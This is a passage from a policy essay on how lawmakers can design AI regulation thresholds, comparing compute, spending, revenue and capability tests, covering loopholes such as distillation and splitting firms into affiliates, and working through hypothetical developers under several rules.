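*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) proposes that AI governance start with what people use a model for and whether its training data suits that purpose. It offers the analogy that small Fiats driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than large, more powerful pickup trucks driven slowly by careful drivers.

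Frazier and Reddie want developers to disclose where their data came from, so that an industry body or government agency can rate the model for particular uses. They would keep compute as a possible reason for closer scrutiny. Their approach works well for accidents. For example, a model trained mainly on records from North American hospitals may give bad advice in a rural African clinic, however little compute it took to build.

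It does much less about deliberate attacks, because criminals won't apply for a rating. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can't detect dangerous behaviour that a model acquired during training, and that rules on use can become very broad. Their example is a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that could arguably have made a company write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media. Such broad rules restrict liberty by making ordinary people and businesses justify harmless activities, although a law limited to a few sensitive uses would avoid most of this.

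### Preparing for attacks that get through

If none of these rules can stop every small group, governments can also try to make attacks less damaging. The most pessimistic view is that no threshold will hold for long. a16z says that people who can't get a powerful model from an American company can easily get one from abroad, and that bad actors tend not to follow rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not go that far, but they think that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, that would amply justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

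The second half of Anthropic's framework describes what such investment might include. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, improve ventilation in schools and hospitals, and build systems that can detect unfamiliar diseases as well as known ones. They would also send engineers to help water utilities and small hospitals secure their computers, and prepare to process 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each in less than a week.

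Anthropic's main argument for starting now is that these defences take years to build and nobody can improvise them in a crisis. They also work against attackers of any size. Respirators and disease surveillance would be useful in a natural pandemic too.

Resilience becomes more valuable as thresholds fail. Suppose ten groups would each cause an outbreak that killed 10,000 people, and a rule stops eight of them. Preparations that halve the deaths in each outbreak would save 10,000 of the 20,000 people the other two groups would otherwise kill. If AI spreads and the rule then stops only two groups, the same preparations would save 40,000 of 80,000 people. A government that waited until the rule had failed before preparing would face the most dangerous years without these preparations in place.

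These numbers also show why resilience isn't a substitute for rules. Even with the preparations, 40,000 people die under a weak rule, compared with 10,000 under a strong one. A respirator doesn't protect against a bomb, and better-defended power grids would not have stopped one consultant from building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service.

Restricting access can also reduce resilience. Defenders need good models to find and fix flaws, and many of those who most need help are small, such as rural utilities and school districts. If only large institutions can use the best models, these small defenders may have to use weaker ones against attackers who have leaked copies of the best. Anthropic proposes that governments help developers check users' identities so that developers can safely release defensive tools to many more organisations.

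Resilience mostly costs money, and the public would pay much of it, which is convenient for AI companies. But some measures also affect privacy. Disease surveillance may involve collecting health data. Anthropic also wants governments to combine developers' records of misuse with their own intelligence, and to encourage companies to keep data briefly so that this is possible. Strict limits on who can see the records would matter more than the records' stated purpose, because another government could later use them to look for critics instead of criminals.

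None of these options serves all three purposes of a size test for every kind of danger, so a lawmaker will usually need more than one.

| Option | Does it estimate capability? | Does it identify someone who can bear duties? | Does it spare small actors? | Main cost to liberty or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending above $1 billion a year | Well for building frontier models, badly for using them | Yes, the developer | Yes | Low, since regulators need only company accounts |
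| Identity checks on cloud customers | Only for people who rent many chips | Yes, if the named owner is the real one | Only if the threshold is high | Records of what people compute, which grow as the threshold falls |
| Tiered access to models | Fairly well while developers keep the weights | Yes, the registered user | In the lowest tier | Less anonymity, and power for whoever approves users |
| Number of agents or tokens | Only for digital labour | No | Yes, including dangerous ones | Monitoring of individual accounts |
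| Limits on materials | Well where an attack needs something rare | Yes, the buyer and seller | Mostly, because few people need the materials | Inspections and scrutiny of confidential designs |
| Figures for harm | Only through forecasts, or after the event | Not without another rule | Not without another rule | Mistaken orders against harmless models |
| Rules for particular uses | Poorly, though they can reflect the risk of accidents | Yes, the developer or user | Only with an exemption | Paperwork for harmless activities |
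| Resilience | No | No | Yes, if the public pays | Health surveillance and stored records of AI use |

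## Drafting a threshold that lasts

Lawmakers who combine several of these tests have to word them carefully, because companies' lawyers will search the text for gaps. A drafter has to decide what to measure, how to join the conditions, what period they cover, which entities count as one developer, who may change the figures, and what happens to a developer near the threshold.

### What to measure and what to count

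Arnold and Bernardo would use compute as a first filter for AI developers and pair it with capability tests. Only the few developers near the compute threshold need an exact count of their compute, and they have an incentive to undercount.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the technical work that goes into developing a model, including generating data, training versions that the developer later abandons, and training any larger model used to train the final one. It objects that DeepSeek's published cost for V3 omitted the cost of R1, a stronger model used to train V3.

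Suppose a company trains five candidate models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases the best. Counting only the released model puts the company well below California's threshold of 10²⁶, while counting all five gives 2 × 10²⁶, double the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded versions. This is partly right, because the four failures do not add much to the fifth model's abilities, but choosing the best of five does improve the product, and a company could relabel useful work as a failure. Counting every version seems better for a first filter, because a mistake mostly means that the company runs an unnecessary test.

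Casper and colleagues make an exception for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, so that this work doesn't push a developer over a threshold. Developers could abuse the exception, because much safety training also makes a model more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to provide an itemised account that auditors can check, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.

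They would also exclude models and data that others have published for free. A developer might try to exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then resuming training from the published copy. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and inference

Even an honest count of training compute can miss a capable model, because some techniques produce similar abilities with less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines these techniques.

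By one estimate, distillation can reduce the training compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. A company could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it private, and sell a model distilled from it with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One remedy is to cover any model distilled from one above the threshold. Another is to divide the threshold by ten for all distilled models, which also covers a model distilled from one just below the original threshold.

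Covering models distilled from large teachers is easier to defend than dividing the threshold by ten, because the factor of ten is rough. One distilled model that Pistillo and Villalobos cite took 50 times less compute, and a team of six built another. Dividing by ten would also lower the EU threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, about $1.4 million of computing at the prices used earlier, and bring in many small firms. But a developer that distils a competitor's model by buying its outputs may not know how much compute the teacher took, so the law could presume that the teacher was above the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise.

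For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a cut-off of 15% of the original training compute. They reason that a model's measured error has to fall by about 2% before anyone can be confident that it has improved. On a standard scaling formula, that takes this much compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

That is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to a cut-off of 15%. Fine-tuning above the cut-off would count towards the threshold, as would several smaller rounds that together exceed it. People who adapt open models with less fine-tuning than that would remain exempt.

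This rule catches a developer that disguises a second training run as fine-tuning, but it does little about narrow, dangerous skills. The five people who spent $50,000 adapting a model used less than a thousandth of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved models using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on inference. It suggests that a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might, by making repeated attempts, gain an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert this extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the training total. Under their proposal, the law would treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it used 1,000 times the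 usual inference on each request.

A threshold that counted inference would be hard to apply, since users often decide how long a model works, and the model's legal status could change from one request to the next. It makes more sense to leave inference out of the count and deal with it in the capability tests.

Developers might also divide a training run between several data centres. This can avoid a rule that applies to each cluster, as the supercomputer controls showed, but not one that counts all the computation used for a model, wherever it takes place. Such a rule is harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but says competent developers could probably hide such traffic.

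### "And", "or" and the accounting period

Each condition that a drafter adds with "and", as California did with revenue for its heavier duties, gives developers another way to avoid the rule, because they need to stay below only one threshold. Adding conditions with "or" makes the rule harder to avoid but may bring in more harmless developers.

A sensible rule is to join signs of capability with "or" and to add conditions that spare small firms a burden with "and". A law could cover any developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold or shows a dangerous ability in tests. It could then require expensive paperwork only from covered developers that also have high revenue or spending. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model would apply regardless of the developer's finances.

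Casper and colleagues want separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. If compute were the only trigger, a developer could stay below the threshold by paying people to write data, which takes no computation, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheaper but takes a lot. The developer could avoid a threshold based only on cost by doing the reverse.

The accounting period also affects when a developer is covered. California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that grows from $50 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids some of this delay by including spending planned for the current year. A total over several years also keeps a developer covered after one unusually expensive year. Training compute should have no accounting period, because otherwise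 a developer could pause a run over New Year and reset its compute count to zero.

### Who counts as one developer

SB 53's definitions, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, mention affiliates only in relation to revenue. If one affiliate starts training a model and another finishes, their lawyers might argue that neither has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. A court could well reject that argument, but a drafter can prevent it by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute condition as well.

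American law already has several ways to treat separate companies as one. The most useful here is common control, which typically depends on who has the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. Developers can usually determine this before they start training. A fixed test such as BIS's suspended 50% ownership rule is simpler, but owners can avoid it by holding 49%.

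Common-control rules can also combine companies that have little to do with each other. In 2020 American start-ups feared that they would not qualify for pandemic loans for small businesses, because the rules might count the staff of other companies their investors controlled as part of their own. A law on AI could count companies separately if they share an owner but no models, researchers or computing power.

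The **integrated enterprise** test comes from employment law, where splitting a firm can also take it below a size threshold. The main federal ban on discrimination at work applies only to employers with at least 15 staff. When related companies each have fewer, courts often consider whether they share operations, management, control over employment, and ownership or finances, with no single factor being decisive. A version for AI could consider whether companies share model weights, research staff and clusters. This test is harder to evade than an ownership test, but its outcome is harder to predict, so it works best as a backup.

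**Veil piercing** lets a court hold owners responsible for a company's debts or wrongs despite its separate legal existence. Courts usually require evidence that the owners abused the separation, for example by mixing the company's money with their own, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court confirmed that a parent company is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary. Veil piercing may help a government collect a fine from the owners of a company with no assets, but it is too slow and uncertain a way to determine who must file a safety report.

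None of these doctrines fits two independent companies that agree to build a model together. Casper and colleagues would count formal partners as a single developer. A drafter could also count companies that have no contract but coordinate to avoid a threshold, although investigators would then have to prove that intent.

### How fast a fixed figure drifts

Even if nobody evades a compute threshold, better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the compute they need falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

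compute needed = original compute ÷ rᵗ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 for r, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, with computing held at $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
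| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | $56,000 |

Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. That measure is close to what a regulator wants to know, but the headline figure depends partly on subjective weights.

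*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. If so, a small developer would gain less than these rates imply. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, some of which is generated by stronger models. For a threshold meant to prevent disasters, it doesn't matter whether a dangerous model became cheap to build through a clever method or through distillation.

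A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models would have to rise over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years to keep pace with them. Going by Epoch AI's best guess, it would have to fall to 10²⁴ over the same period to keep covering the same capability. These figures differ by a factor of 2,500, so lawmakers have to specify which purpose an update should serve.

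### Who may change the figure

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed figure that only the legislature can change | Developers can plan around it | It drifts until lawmakers act |
| Annual recommendations, as in California | Lawmakers regularly get new evidence | They can ignore it |
| A delegated act, as in the EU | Officials can move the threshold without a new statute | They still need time, and elected bodies can object |
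| Designation below the threshold, as in the EU | Officials can respond to one dangerous model | They have to know about it, and developers have less certainty |

California's lawmakers replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's scope with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acts on them that year, an ordinary bill will take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. By Epoch AI's best guess, developers will then need only 10²⁴ FLOP to achieve what required 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 took effect.

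The review might not recommend a lower figure. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so the department could reasonably propose raising the threshold. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere, whether developers can determine their status early and easily, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria for a clear rule, but they do not ensure that the rule still covers dangerous models.

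California may also change its approach. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If lawmakers agree, a size threshold would matter less for deciding which companies have any duties, but the state would still have to decide how much testing to require of a start-up.

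In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This process is much faster than passing a new law, and the Commission can designate individual models in the meantime.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three common worries about giving officials this power: companies may face sudden changes, officials may extend the law far beyond its purpose, and officials may lack the expertise to choose a good figure. They recommend reviews on a predictable schedule, a competent agency with enough staff, and a clause that limits what officials can change in an update. Such a clause might allow officials to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk.

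The range in the table is too wide to set an automatic yearly reduction, although one would save officials work. After two years, the right reduction could be anywhere from fourfold to 2,500-fold. It seems better to let an agency raise or lower the threshold within limits the legislature sets, and designate individual models between reviews.

### Cases near the threshold

A sharp threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP gives developers a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵. A law can reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties. For example, developers above half the threshold might file a short report on their compute, and those above the full threshold would have to test their models.

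A drafter can copy the EU's rebuttable presumption to exempt harmless models above the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law could also relieve developers of some duties later, for instance if a model has fallen out of use or has not contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. Such exemptions should be easy to withdraw, because someone may find a dangerous way to adapt the model.

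### Four developers under four rules

Four hypothetical developers illustrate how these choices interact. One is a retailer whose model is harmless, and the other three have built models with a dangerous ability. In this example, the count for an adapted open model includes only the computation used to adapt it.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
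| A retailer | $40 billion | $300 million | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| A 30-person laboratory | $20 million | $2 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| A ten-person team adapting an open model | None | $200,000 | Less than 10²³ |
| A firm split into three equal affiliates | $600 million in total | $1.2 billion in total | 2.4 × 10²⁵ in total |

The rules set thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for compute, $500 million for revenue and $1 billion a year for spending. Under the capability rule, every developer above the compute threshold must test its model, and faces heavier duties only if the tests find something dangerous. Officials can also designate a dangerous model below that threshold.

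| Developer | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Spending | Capability test and designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Caught needlessly | Caught needlessly | Not caught | Has to test, but has no heavier duties |
| Laboratory | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Ten-person team | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if officials find it |
| Split firm, affiliates counted separately | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if officials find it |
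| Split firm, affiliates counted together | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The rule that requires both compute and revenue does worst. If it counts the affiliates separately, it covers only the harmless retailer. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt the retailer, but the rule would then cover nobody, because the firm's combined total is too low and the laboratory has too little revenue.

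A spending threshold does well in this example, though the example's figures make it look more reliable than it is. It produces no false alarms and misses only the ten-person team once the affiliates count as one. With other figures, it would catch a retailer that spent $1.5 billion a year on harmless AI and miss a dangerous laboratory that spent $900 million.

The capability rule gives the best results, but it puts the retailer through a round of tests and depends on officials hearing about the ten-person team, perhaps from a cloud provider or a worried team member. If they don't hear, the best chance to prevent the harm was before the original developer published the weights.

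If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a newcomer could match the laboratory's model two years later with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $2 million. The newcomer would fall below both the compute and spending thresholds without splitting itself up or hiding any computation. Officials could then cover it only by designating its model, unless they had already lowered the compute threshold.
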